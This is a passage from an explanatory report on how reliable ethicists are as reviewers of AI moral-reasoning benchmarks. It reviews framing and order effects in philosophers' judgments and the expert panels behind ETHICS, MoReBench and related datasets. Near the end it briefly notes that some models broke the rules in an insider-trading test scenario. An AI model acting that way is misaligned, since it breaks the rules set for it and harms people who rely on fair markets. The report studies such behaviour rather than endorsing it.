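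She applied this method to experiments on moral judgment published up to 2014, including the 2012 experiment with philosophers. Across the 30 statistically significant effects, an average of 79.8% of judgments stayed the same, so order or wording changed about one in five.

Some of her choices make this estimate too high and others too low. She left experiments that found no effect out of the average, which exaggerates how often judgments change overall. But subtraction misses people who shift in opposite directions. She also excluded experiments in which participants chose an option without it being clear that the question was a moral one, such as Tversky and Kahneman's disease scenario. This is reasonable for assessing moral beliefs, which was her purpose, but many benchmarks include questions about what someone should do. Applying her method to the 2015 experiment gives 30% for the ethics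 specialists' equivalence ratings and 47% for the philosophers' choices between the two programs.

Demaree-Cotton was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to justify belief without further support. He gave a 45% chance of error as an example of too high a risk. She thinks 80% stability is probably good enough for a belief held provisionally. A benchmark builder needs more than this, because an item usually gets no further review once it is approved. If one approval in five depended on order, the same reviewer would have decided differently on 40 pairs in a benchmark of 200 had the order been different.

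That figure is probably too pessimistic for most benchmarks. Demaree-Cotton points out that the experiments mainly used strange dilemmas with no clear answer, and that in other areas of psychology framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong views. Reviewers are unlikely to approve the red and green shop signs in one order and reject them in the other. But Nick's car is an everyday case, and asking whether it is worse to cheat a friend than a stranger is much like asking whether it is worse to keep a family's money than a chain's. Order effects are most likely to matter in pairs like these, where a reviewer can see some reason for both answers.

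It is also unclear whether case order sways everyone occasionally or a minority of people nearly always. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between. The difference matters to a benchmark builder who relies on a single ethicist, because if order sways only a minority, it could affect nearly all of that person's approvals or almost none of them.

### Later evidence

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work confirmed the order findings and that irrelevant extra options can also influence philosophers. It cautions that researchers have tested moral philosophers for only a handful of effects. The largest independent check on the trolley result is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which found a 12-point order effect on Switch. It recorded separate verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, so it supports the claim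 that the verdict on Switch is unstable but does not provide a second measurement of how ethics specialists rate pairs.

Random assignment can reveal an order effect only if different people see different orders. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested that the whole profession may have been subject to the same order effect. Thomson introduced Loop, the case with the curving sidetrack, in the context of the ordinary trolley case, Switch, and many moral philosophers think it is permissible to turn the trolley in Loop. Otsuka wondered whether they would think so if they had first seen a looping case alongside Footbridge. He tried this order on undergraduates who had not yet seen Switch, and most of those who gave an opinion judged it wrong to turn the trolley in his own version of Loop.

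An experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her table, suggests the same thing. After reading Footbridge, 56% of participants denied that it was permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, compared with 34% after reading Switch. If Otsuka's conjecture is right, ethicists who learned the cases in the usual order could agree about Loop, and give the same answer each time a builder asked, because of the order in which Thomson happened to publish the cases.

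## Other biases in philosophers' judgments and the dispute over moral expertise

Besides case order and the choice between "saved" and "die", many other things might sway an ethicist, such as a change of narrator or an extra option. A benchmark builder needs to know about these too. Researchers have tested a few of them on philosophers, and the results have contributed to a dispute about whether ethicists have any special skill in judging cases.

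### Five framing effects in moral scenarios

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann took five biases from research on decision-making, wrote a moral scenario for each, and compared moral philosophers with laypeople. As they explain on Daily Nous, they registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. Every participant rated all five scenarios. Half saw wordings expected to raise agreement with a moral claim, and the rest saw wordings expected to lower it.

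In the scenario called Focus, a shark is swimming toward five people. Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The scenario had already mentioned both outcomes, so neither ending gave participants new information.

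| Scenario | Source of the bias | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Question mentions the people saved or the person killed | Clear effect | No clear effect |
| Prospect | Outcomes appear as lives saved or as deaths | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Accounting | People sort equal losses into different mental categories | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Decoy | An inferior option makes a similar one look better | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
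| Perspective | The person acting is oneself or someone else | No clear effect | No clear effect |

"Weak evidence" means that the result was significant only by a lenient test that counts only shifts in the expected direction. With all five scenarios combined, framing affected both groups. The effect was larger in laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance.

The philosophers seem to have done better on Focus, but a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other do not show that the groups differ. In a comment on the post, Schwitzgebel asked whether the philosophers' smaller effects on Focus and Prospect would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, since testing five scenarios gives five chances of a fluke. Wiegmann replied that they had not applied one. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, which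 gives 0.01. The Prospect result (p = 0.006) would pass. Wiegmann conceded that the Focus result would not, though he would still bet on finding it again.

Another commenter questioned whether the wording in Focus is irrelevant, because "killed" may suggest that Carl intends to kill. Horvath answered that nothing in the scenario suggests this. Wiegmann added that even a bad motive would not change what Carl should do, though it might change how much blame he deserves.

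### Irrelevant options

Some benchmark items offer several courses of action, and which options are included can affect how people judge each one. In the 1990s, the philosopher Peter Unger argued that people would stop objecting to pushing the man in Footbridge if the case included enough other options. Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer tested this on laypeople and moral philosophers, and report in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020) that extra options raised ratings for pushing.

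Kauppinen reports in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that the ethicists' version of Footbridge had nine people on the track, and that 32% of those who saw it first found pushing acceptable. Other ethicists began with a case that offered six options, including pushing one man, dropping two people through a trapdoor, diverting a second train and killing four, and letting the nine die. In that case, 49% accepted pushing the man, and 55% accepted pushing when they then saw Footbridge.

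An extra option can be morally relevant, since pushing is harder to justify if the agent could save the nine in a less objectionable way. But that should have made the ethicists less willing to accept pushing, and they became more willing. Footbridge was also the same for everyone, so the 23-point gap came from what the ethicists had read beforehand. As with the order effects on Switch, they might have learned something from the earlier case, but it is hard to say what.

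Kauppinen attributes the result to a decoy. Dropping two people is much like pushing one but kills one more person, so pushing looks good in comparison. He thinks almost nobody can weigh six options at once and that ethicists sensibly refuse to try, preferring to compare two cases that differ in one respect. If so, ethicists are better suited to reviewing paired cases than cases with many options. But a benchmark builder should keep the two kinds of item apart on a review form, because a complicated case could influence the judgment of a simple pair that follows it.

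### "You" or "Jim"

People often judge their own acts differently from the same acts by others, a pattern known as *actor-observer bias*. This matters to benchmark builders because many treat a change of narrator as a harmless edit. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) gave philosophers with PhDs at a conference a case by Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to execute 20 villagers but will free 19 if a visitor shoots one. The visitor was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. A second experiment varied the bystander in Switch in the same way.

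| Judgment | Group | "You" version | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor is obligated to shoot | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| The visitor is obligated to shoot | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Flipping the switch is permissible | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| Flipping the switch is permissible | Undergraduates in an earlier experiment | 65% | 90% |

Each group's answers changed between the two versions, but in opposite directions. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' moral judgments differ from other people's but are no more reliable.

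These samples are very small. If about half of the 62 philosophers saw each version, the true gap could be from about 7 to 47 points. Horvath and Wiegmann tested the same bias with their Perspective scenario, in a study designed to detect much smaller effects, and found no clear sign of it in either group. They conclude that the bias is probably not real and mention another failed replication. Tobia and colleagues also recruited philosophers of all kinds, and accept that their results do not challenge a claim of expertise made only for ethicists. These two experiments deserve little weight in building a benchmark.

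Kauppinen reports a useful objection from Demaree-Cotton about the paired cases in these experiments. Philosophers know morally relevant facts about themselves that they do not know about a stranger called Jim, so they might trust their own motives but not his. Tobia and colleagues reply that anyone using this defense must show that philosophers do think their own motives are better, and that they are right to think so. Whether or not this defense succeeds, changing "Jim" to "you" can change what readers assume about the case.

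Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich also reported in 2013 that a clean smell affected philosophers' moral judgments. A smell gives readers no information about a case, so if that result holds up, this defence would not apply to it.

### Sincere approval and unaffected judgment

Almost all the philosophers who took these tests would presumably agree that the "saved" and "die" wordings describe the same outcomes, yet the wording affected their choices. An ethicist can therefore sincerely and correctly call a feature irrelevant even though it sways their own verdicts.

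In such a case, the sign-off is sound, because it is a claim about what should affect a verdict, and people can know that a factor should not affect their verdict and still be influenced by it. Similarly, in a familiar optical illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who has just measured both.

But the sign-off is no evidence that the reviewer's verdicts on single cases are unbiased. A builder also can't infer from it that a model that fails the pair is less consistent than ethicists. To compare them, the builder would have to give each version to a separate group of ethicists and measure the difference between the groups' answers.

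The bias can also affect the sign-off if reviewers rely on how each version strikes them. They can check the disease pair by subtraction, but there is no such calculation for the family-shop pair.

Reviewers are unlikely to solve this problem by watching for their own biases. Horvath and Wiegmann argue that nobody can predict without empirical evidence which biases moral philosophers will resist. Wiegmann had expected philosophers to be immune to the "saved" and "die" wording until he learned of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results.

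### The expertise defence

Until the early 2010s, nearly all experiments on bias in judgments about philosophical cases used laypeople. Many philosophers responded with the *expertise defence*, the argument that trained philosophers need not share the biases found in laypeople. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, cites the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's comparison with mathematicians, whom nobody distrusts merely because ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about the sizes of infinite collections.

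The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that we should presume professional philosophers are substantially better than laypeople at thought experiments, and that anyone who denies this bears the burden of proof. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues replied that experts in other fields train their intuitions on clear and immediate feedback, which philosophers do not get. A philosopher can misjudge Footbridge for an entire career without feedback like the loss a chess player may suffer minutes after misjudging a position.

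Nado observes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of this debate has been about who has to provide the evidence. That question matters less to a benchmark builder, who needs an estimate of how often reviewers are wrong.

Kauppinen defends philosophers' expertise but accepts that the comparison with science does not establish it. He distinguishes three kinds of error that training might prevent, which can be applied to the family-shop pair:

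- In a *construal error*, the reviewer misunderstands the case, for instance by missing that the customer noticed the extra $20.
- In a *focusing error*, the reviewer understands the case but reacts to a superficial detail, such as a charming description of the family.
- In a *classificatory error*, the reviewer attends to the right facts but draws the wrong moral conclusion, for instance that the family's loss is irrelevant when it matters.

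Philosophers spend years constructing and discussing cases, so they probably make fewer construal errors than laypeople. Their advantage on Focus, if it is real, suggests that they also resist some focusing errors. The lack of feedback matters most for classificatory errors. Kauppinen admits that no test will reveal such an error, though he thinks philosophers benefit from precise distinctions, such as the one between overriding a person's right for a good reason and violating it.

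Horvath and Wiegmann found that the two groups' judgments were fairly close, much closer than those of experts and beginners in chess or mathematics. They think experiments might at best support a piecemeal version of the defence, on which ethicists are less prone than laypeople to particular biases in particular conditions. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* also offers only a partial defence, based on distinguishing types of philosophical expertise. A benchmark builder could use a piecemeal defence only for biases that researchers have already tested.

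### Whether quick verdicts test the right skill

Rini points out that philosophers could be experts either by having less biased intuitions than laypeople or by using equally biased intuitions more carefully. In 1951, John Rawls proposed basing moral theory only on *considered judgments*, which people make with confidence, mainly about ordinary cases, and which stay the same over time. If philosophers follow his advice, they discard many of their first reactions before these can do harm. An experiment that requires everyone to answer cannot distinguish considered judgments from guesses.

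Rini also finds it puzzling that case order affected philosophers' answers about famous cases, since someone who already has an opinion about Switch could simply repeat it. She suggests that the affected philosophers may have been inattentive, may never have formed an opinion, or may have known that their opinion was unstable. In the first PhilPapers survey, only 47.9% of the philosophers in the main target group firmly accepted one of the two answers on Switch, and the others leaned toward an answer or gave a different response. In Rini's view, the experiments threaten the expertise defence only if philosophers are unaware that their judgments are unstable on questions where they claim expertise.

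Some evidence suggests that people can tell when their judgments are unstable. Rini cites an experiment by Jennifer Wright in which order had less effect on laypeople's confident judgments than on their hesitant ones. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman later did not detect less bias among philosophers who reported a stable opinion or claimed expertise. This counts against Rini's explanation, although a single questionnaire is a weaker test than the one she proposes. She would question the same philosophers twice, at separate times, record their confidence, and let them say they have no settled view.

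Kauppinen objects that the experiments remove the context in which philosophers exercise their skill. Philosophers usually consider a case to test a principle, such as the claim that it is always wrong to cause a death to prevent others. They know the rival principles and have similar cases in mind. Participants in an experiment see only the scenario and have nothing at stake, and Kauppinen says he would finish such a survey as quickly as possible.

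He doubts that any experiment could test philosophers' expertise properly, and suggests relying instead on one's own judgment of their work or on peer review. That makes his claim hard to check. He also acknowledges a point Rini made to him, that philosophers immersed in a debate have the most context but may also be the most biased, because they are already committed to one side.

These objections are better defences of philosophical research than of benchmark review. A reviewer with 200 pairs to approve reads one short scenario after another, with no theory under discussion, and may have to answer "yes" or "no" to each. If Rini and Kauppinen are right, an ethicist's training helps least in these conditions. But review resembles ordinary philosophy in one respect, because the reviewer sees both versions together and has a definite question to answer about how they differ.

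### Reviews based on written argument

A benchmark builder could make review more like ordinary philosophical work by asking ethicists to write down their arguments and reply to each other's objections. Kauppinen expects such criticism to catch many mistakes. If a philosopher condemned pushing a man off the footbridge but not dropping him through a trapdoor, colleagues would ask what relevant difference there was between the two acts and check whether it mattered in other cases. Philosophers can also test a verdict against independently plausible principles.

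This sort of criticism works best against someone who claims that a difference matters. A reviewer who writes "I see no relevant difference" gives colleagues no specific claim to criticize. Written review can test that judgment only if someone proposes differences that might matter and requires the reviewer to explain why they don't.

The evidence is indirect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman instructed philosophers to reflect, but this did not measurably reduce their bias. Kauppinen cites an unpublished study by David Colaço and colleagues in which several ways of encouraging reflection had no significant effect on laypeople's judgments. But a person reflecting alone does not have to answer a critic. In 2015, case order no longer affected philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Kauppinen finds this encouraging because it suggests that philosophers do not simply adapt their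 principles to their latest verdicts.

Written argument could also do harm, because an ethicist whose first reaction depended on the wording might defend that reaction so skilfully that colleagues accept it. No published experiment appears to measure framing effects in ethicists before and after they exchange written arguments, so it is unknown whether this kind of review would reduce them.

### Judgments about relevance

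The experiments with philosophers measured their verdicts on acts or their agreement with general principles. A sign-off is instead a judgment about which features of a case matter, and such judgments may be more stable. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that whatever people decide about killing one person to save five, they are unlikely to deny that the death counts against it.

Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested this idea on laypeople in the UK. In one experiment, 98 participants read a version of the disease scenario with 600 lives at risk. The share who chose the certain program was 66% when the outcomes were worded as people being saved and 20% when they were worded as people dying. The wording affected judgments of relevance less. In the "die" version, 92% agreed that the 400 deaths counted against the certain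 program, while 74% in the "saved" version agreed that 400 people not being saved counted against it. Agreement with three similar statements did not change significantly.

The order of the cases also had some influence. In the experiment with the most carefully worded question, 93% of participants who saw Switch first agreed that saving five people was at least one moral reason to divert the trolley, compared with 75% of those who first read about pushing a man off a bridge. In another experiment, about one in five people contradicted themselves, for example by saying that a bystander's death counted against pushing him but not against diverting the trolley toward him. An 18-point shift would matter to a benchmark builder who relies on one reviewer, although Andow describes the framing effects as minor.

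Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some of Andow's participants had misread the question as asking whether the act was permissible overall. He repeated two of the experiments on new participants. Half saw the original questions. The other half first said what the agent should do, then judged whether each effect, considered on its own, counted for or against the act.

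| Result | Original questions | Clearer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the stated effect counts, first experiment | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement that the stated effect counts, second experiment | 66% | 87% |
| Inconsistent answers, first experiment | 23% | 10% |
| Inconsistent answers, second experiment | 26% | 12% |
| Saving five counts in favor of diverting the trolley, Switch first | 91% | 95% |
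| Saving five counts in favor of diverting the trolley, Switch second | 62% | 93% |

The order effect disappeared with the clearer questions. Only about 90% of participants answered a simple logic question correctly, so carelessness could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Dabbagh changed several things at once, including the response scale, so it is unclear which change helped most. But his results are a good reason to ask reviewers to judge the act and the varied feature separately.

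These results may not carry over to ethicists' sign-offs. Dabbagh and Andow asked laypeople whether features that obviously matter, such as a death, count for or against an act. Certifying that a feature does not matter is harder, especially when its relevance is debatable, as with who owns a shop. Andow warns that judgments of relevance may be less stable in subtler cases, and calls for tests on experts. No published experiment appears to have tested whether order or wording affects ethicists' judgments that the feature varied between two versions of a case is irrelevant.

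## How benchmark builders have chosen and used ethicists

Benchmark builders rely on philosophers for several tasks. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) relabelled part of a well-known benchmark. For MoReBench, Chiu and colleagues had experts write scoring criteria. *Discerning What Matters* compares philosophers' answers to moral scenarios with those of laypeople and language models. Machidon and colleagues collected moral labels and the reasons for them from annotators who may or may not be philosophers.

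| | Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin | Chiu and colleagues | *Discerning What Matters* | Machidon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two academic philosophers | 53 experts, 64.2% with doctorates | One expert to choose scenarios, 12 philosophers to answer them | Five annotators, training not stated |
| Recruitment | The paper's own authors | Paid experts with a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience | Philosophers from the authors' networks | A pool with a Central European background |
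| Reviewers per item | Not stated | Two | One for choosing, three for answering | Three |
| Task | Relabel 300 prompts | Write scoring criteria, and grade answers against them | Choose 12 of 30 scenarios; say what matters in each and why | Label 500 items and give reasons |
| How disagreement was settled | Not stated | Second expert edited the criteria, then the research team reviewed them | Authors picked one answer per scenario | Majority vote |
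| Published agreement | None | Kappa of 0.75, on grading | 73%, among lay judges of the answers | 88% on labels (kappa of 0.755) |

### ETHICS and its relabelling

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020. According to Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, it is probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical abilities of language models. Three of its five categories are named after moral theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics), and the other two are justice and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied the labels, and none of the dataset's creators had professional training in ethics.

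The philosophers Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three theory-based categories. Each utilitarianism prompt pairs two scenarios, the first of which is supposed to be more pleasant. They disagreed with the crowdworkers' label on 19% of these pairs. Because the sample was small, the rate for the whole category could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. They also found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts lacked context needed to answer correctly. Another 18% of the deontology prompts did not test ethical reasoning, because anyone who knows what is physically impossible can answer them. They give no rates for virtue ethics.

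Machidon and colleagues formed a similar impression of the dataset. When they chose 500 ETHICS items for their own experiment, they left out many that a reader could answer from factual plausibility or cues in the wording.

The 19% is the rate at which the philosophers and crowdworkers disagreed, and it equals the crowdworkers' error rate only if the philosophers were always right. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin argue that their training makes their labels more expert. But philosophers have no obvious advantage in judging which of two evenings was more pleasant, so their labels on these pairs may be no more reliable than the crowdworkers' labels.

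Ethicists' training is more useful for a different criticism, that pleasantness is the wrong thing to ask about. Only hedonists, who are one kind of utilitarian, think that only pleasure and pain matter. The deontology prompts have a similar flaw, because they test whether a model can follow rules, which a rule utilitarian also does. Even with perfect labels, the dataset would not measure how well a model follows each theory. Labellers could agree on every prompt without noticing this problem with the questions.

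Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin do not say whether they worked independently or how often they agreed. If each of them labelled all 300 prompts alone, their rate of agreement would indicate how much to trust the new labels, but if they divided the prompts or discussed each one, there is only one judgment per prompt. They think a moral psychology questionnaire, which its developers tested for validity across cultures, is a more promising starting point than moral theory, and they do not propose recruiting more philosophers.

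### MoReBench's experts

Chiu and colleagues wanted people with a PhD relating to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. Of their 53 experts, 34 (64.2%) had a doctorate, counting law degrees. The other 19 had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. The panel was 73.6% male. Forty-seven members came from the United States (54.7% of the panel), the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and only one came from East Asia. A panel like this could easily miss a consideration central to Confucian ethics, for example.

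For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for a good response and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert, who had already shown skill at writing criteria, could add to or edit the list. The research team then reviewed the result.

Chiu and colleagues intended the second review to reduce the influence of any one person's perspective. It probably removed some idiosyncratic criteria. But the second expert began with the first one's list, and someone who reads 20 sensible criteria may not think hard about what is missing. Two experts working independently might have produced quite different lists, but we cannot tell how different because nobody wrote a second list.

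MoReBench also includes 150 scenarios for which experts wrote criteria based on a single moral theory, such as Kantian deontology or Aristotelian virtue ethics. This is a useful model for reviewing paired cases. If a builder asks whether shop ownership matters *to a Kantian*, a consequentialist and a Kantian who both know Kantian theory can give the same answer, and the builder knows what the reviewers have certified.

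### Agreement on applying a criterion

For MoReBench, Chiu and colleagues had three language models respond to each of 100 scenarios. Two experts then independently judged whether each response met each criterion, which produced 7,176 pairs of judgments. The reported kappa of 0.75, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is for these judgments and does not measure agreement on the choice of criteria.

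Suppose one criterion for the cashier case is "Points out that a family would feel the loss of $20 more than a chain would." A Kantian and a consequentialist could read 100 responses and agree every time on whether each one makes this point. Their kappa for that criterion would be 1. The Kantian might still think the criterion should not be there, because the customer has to return the money regardless of who can afford to lose it.

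The kappa of 0.75 is therefore good evidence that the criteria are clear enough for two people to apply them similarly. Builders need this clarity, especially because a language model does the final grading. In its worst category, MoReBench's grading model matched one expert's judgments with an F1 score of 76%, which accounts for both the criteria it missed and those it wrongly credited. But the kappa would be just as high if the criteria were clear and rewarded the wrong things.

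### The test with opposed conclusions

Another MoReBench test comes closer to checking the criteria themselves. Each scenario offers a choice between two actions, and Chiu and colleagues tested whether the criteria favored one of them. They randomly assigned a conclusion to each of 30 scenarios. Six experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for the assigned conclusions, and five other experts wrote equally careful arguments for the opposite ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, the first set of arguments averaged 0.53 and the second 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues conclude that the criteria do not favor one line of reasoning over another.

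The comparison of averages does not support this conclusion. Suppose that in every scenario the criteria gave 0.2 more to the argument for the conclusion their writer preferred. Because of the random assignment, each group would have argued for the preferred conclusion in about half of the scenarios, so both groups would have gained about equally. Their averages would be close even though every set of criteria was biased. To detect such a bias, a researcher would have to record which conclusion each writer preferred and compare the two arguments within each scenario.

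The test gives a rough idea of how well experts do on the benchmark. When people with relevant expertise tried to write a good argument, they earned little more than half of the maximum score. The criteria measure something about quality, since they separated the first group's best arguments from arguments that the same experts had deliberately made worse. But a low score may only mean that an author covered different points from those on the list.

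### What a re-examination of the criteria found

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the experts' work on MoReBench. They suspected that models had scored poorly partly because the experts had listed everything a good response should consider, while the models had simply responded to the scenario. They therefore had models write criteria too, and used a language model to check how many of the experts' points appeared in the models' lists.

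On 100 scenarios, lists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' content. The same models' ordinary responses had scored only 68% to 72% against the experts' criteria. The gap suggests that the models could list many considerations that their ordinary responses had left out.

It is harder to tell whether 89% is good by human standards, because Zhu and Lazar do not report how much of one expert's list a second expert would capture. If the second expert would capture only 70%, the models do better than another expert would, but if the figure is 95%, they still miss points that experts reliably see. The measure may also be too generous, since LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, captured 86.2%, a higher share than one of the three leading models.

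Zhu and Lazar also checked the experts' criteria against MoReBench's own instructions, which say that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and not depend on one line of argument. A language model, GPT-5.4, examined 11,450 criteria and proposed a rewrite for any that broke this rule, and a second model reviewed the rewrites. This process changed 44% of the criteria. Models' average scores then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

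The rise in scores is weak evidence that the original criteria were bad, because a more general criterion is almost always easier to meet. The 44% figure is more informative, but it depends on GPT-5.4, the strictest of the three models that Zhu and Lazar tried as judges. Even if half of its objections were mistaken, more than a fifth of the criteria would still have broken a rule that their writers had received. Neither the second expert nor the research team corrected them, so reviewers who edit other people's work evidently miss many errors.

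Zhu and Lazar compared the models' lists of considerations with the experts' lists on 100 scenarios where the experts' lists seemed most distinctive. Summed over comparisons with 11 models, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in an expert's. This comparison favours the models. About 59% of the points unique to models concerned practical advice, framing or uncertainty, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations. The totals for consequences, harms and benefits were almost equal, with 878 points unique to models and 917 unique to experts. GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which points were unique, and its own lists did best in the comparison.

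Still, these experts were told to cover all the important considerations in a scenario, and they seem to have left some out. A single omission like this could make a reviewer's approval of a paired case wrong.

Zhu and Lazar point out that, without human results on the same task, nobody can tell from their results whether a model that meets 60% of the criteria reasons better or worse than an expert would. The arguments that experts wrote for the test with opposed conclusions are the nearest thing to a human result. However, the experts kept to about 500 words, and Chiu and colleagues note that longer responses tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion.

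### Philosophers from the authors' networks

The second experiment in *Discerning What Matters* tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a story that also had irrelevant details. The researchers took 30 everyday stories, had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words, among other changes, and asked one independent expert in moral philosophy to choose the best 12. They say this gave the test *face validity*, meaning that the items look as if they measure what they should. But another expert might have chosen a different 12, and with only one expert, there is no way to estimate how different.

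The researchers recruited 12 professional philosophers through their own networks, selecting people with expertise in analytic moral philosophy. Each philosopher answered questions about three scenarios, including which features mattered morally and how much. Three philosophers responded to each scenario, and the researchers kept the best of the three responses. The responses they kept came from nine philosophers, all under 45. Seven had a PhD, and seven were men.

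Recruiting through personal networks is a cheap way to find people who understand the task. But colleagues may share blind spots, and friends may know what result the researchers hope for. In this case, the researchers had predicted that philosophers would outperform laypeople, but the philosophers did not.

A group of 586 laypeople compared the answers in pairs and decided, among other things, which one better identified the morally relevant features. The experiment detected no difference on this question between the philosophers' answers and the laypeople's. Three of the six models, all since superseded, did worse than laypeople. The paper estimates that a lay answer would beat one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 59% of the time, one from Gemini 1.5 Flash 55% of the time and one from DeepSeek Chat 53% of the time. In an earlier experiment with published scenarios, which usually mention only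 details that matter, no model did worse than laypeople on this question.

The tie between philosophers and laypeople is weak evidence that training does not help. The judges were laypeople, who may miss subtle points. The selection also favored the lay answers, because for each scenario the researchers chose the best of about five lay answers but the best of only three philosophers' answers. The best of five is likely to be further above its group's average. A fairer experiment would compare typical answers, or at least choose from equal numbers.

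For a builder who needs sign-offs, the philosophers' answers before selection are more useful evidence. Three philosophers read each scenario and listed what mattered in it. If one named a detail that the other two left out, they may have disagreed about its relevance. The paper's published agreement figure measures how often the lay judges agreed with one another, not how often the philosophers named the same features.

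### Matching labels with different grounds

Machidon and colleagues did publish agreement figures for both verdicts and reasons. Three annotators judged each of their 500 items, for example as "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", and two annotators gave the same verdict 88% of the time. In three of the five categories, the annotators also chose the reasons for their verdict from a fixed list.

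For commonsense items, annotators could tick any of ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both annotators ticked by the number that either ticked. If one annotator ticks avoiding harm and telling the truth, and another ticks avoiding harm and keeping promises, they share one of the three principles ticked, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 for commonsense items and 0.265 for deontology items.

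Low overlap in the reasons annotators tick does not always mean they disagree. A cruel lie is both harmful and dishonest, and an annotator who ticks only one of these may accept the other. But when overlap is low, a benchmark builder can infer little from an agreed verdict about the reasons behind it, and so cannot safely extend one reviewer's reason to similar pairs.

Annotators also made something close to a judgment of irrelevance on the deontology items. Each item consists of a duty and an excuse, and annotators said whether the excuse was irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, or whether the duty was impossible to fulfil. In one item, a driver who should pay at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators rejected the excuse, but only two called it irrelevant. Across the deontology items, two annotators chose the same option 63% of the time.

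This is much lower than their 88% agreement on labels, although a question with four options gives people more ways to disagree. Judging an irrelevant excuse also differs from judging an irrelevant feature in a paired case, because the annotator only has to decide whether the excuse bears on one duty. Machidon and colleagues warn that their pool does not cover the full range of philosophical expertise. Ethicists might agree more often because they are used to separating a reason that fails to justify an act from one that makes it worse, or less often because they know more theories on which an odd excuse could matter.

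### Who approves the varied feature

None of the four projects in the table asked reviewers to approve the difference between two versions of a case. The 30-vignette check by Kilov and colleagues is closer to such an approval. But even if their experts had found no fault in 30 randomly chosen vignettes, up to about 10% of the benchmark's cases could still contain a relevant addition.

Other builders have given much of the work to language models. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, three Claude models checked the labels of the added pairs, and an author reviewed the items they flagged and a sample of 30 pairs. The three models come from one company and probably share much of their training, so they may make the same mistakes. If all three miss a problem, the author will see it only if the pair is in the sample. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a model earlier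 in the process. Besides asking it to change an irrelevant detail, they told it to remove one "non-essential" sentence from a post, so the model had to decide what was essential before anyone looked at the result.

Results on the deontology items are a reason for caution about using models to judge whether a detail is irrelevant. Human annotators most often called the excuse irrelevant, whereas leading models called it morally wrong in 57% of their answers. All the models called the toll-booth excuse morally wrong, apparently because stealing a car is wrong, even though the theft does not affect whether the driver owes the toll. A model that mistakes badness for relevance would reject good pairs that contain a shocking but irrelevant detail.

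Builders can also try to make a feature irrelevant by design. Shaw and colleagues put the word "Later" between their emotional stories and the moral question, so that the story would seem to describe an earlier, unconnected event. This rules out some connections, such as a bad smell coming from the scene of the dilemma, but not all of them, since an earlier event can affect what someone owes or how much blame they deserve.

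Some changes to a benchmark item hardly need a reviewer. In a scenario about insider trading, Libert and colleagues varied several details that they class as morally inert. Changing the manager's name or the stock's ticker symbol had a weak to moderate effect on the verdicts of the four models that ever broke the rules, while rewording the whole text had a strong effect. A reviewer can approve a new ticker symbol at a glance but has to check every sentence of a reworded text. Careless approval would therefore be most misleading for rewording, the edit that most affected the models.

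The need for sign-offs may soon grow. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether models are morally competent, meaning that they reach appropriate judgments because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, is a co-author. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news site, the roadmap recommends that each test question include parameters that testers can vary, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

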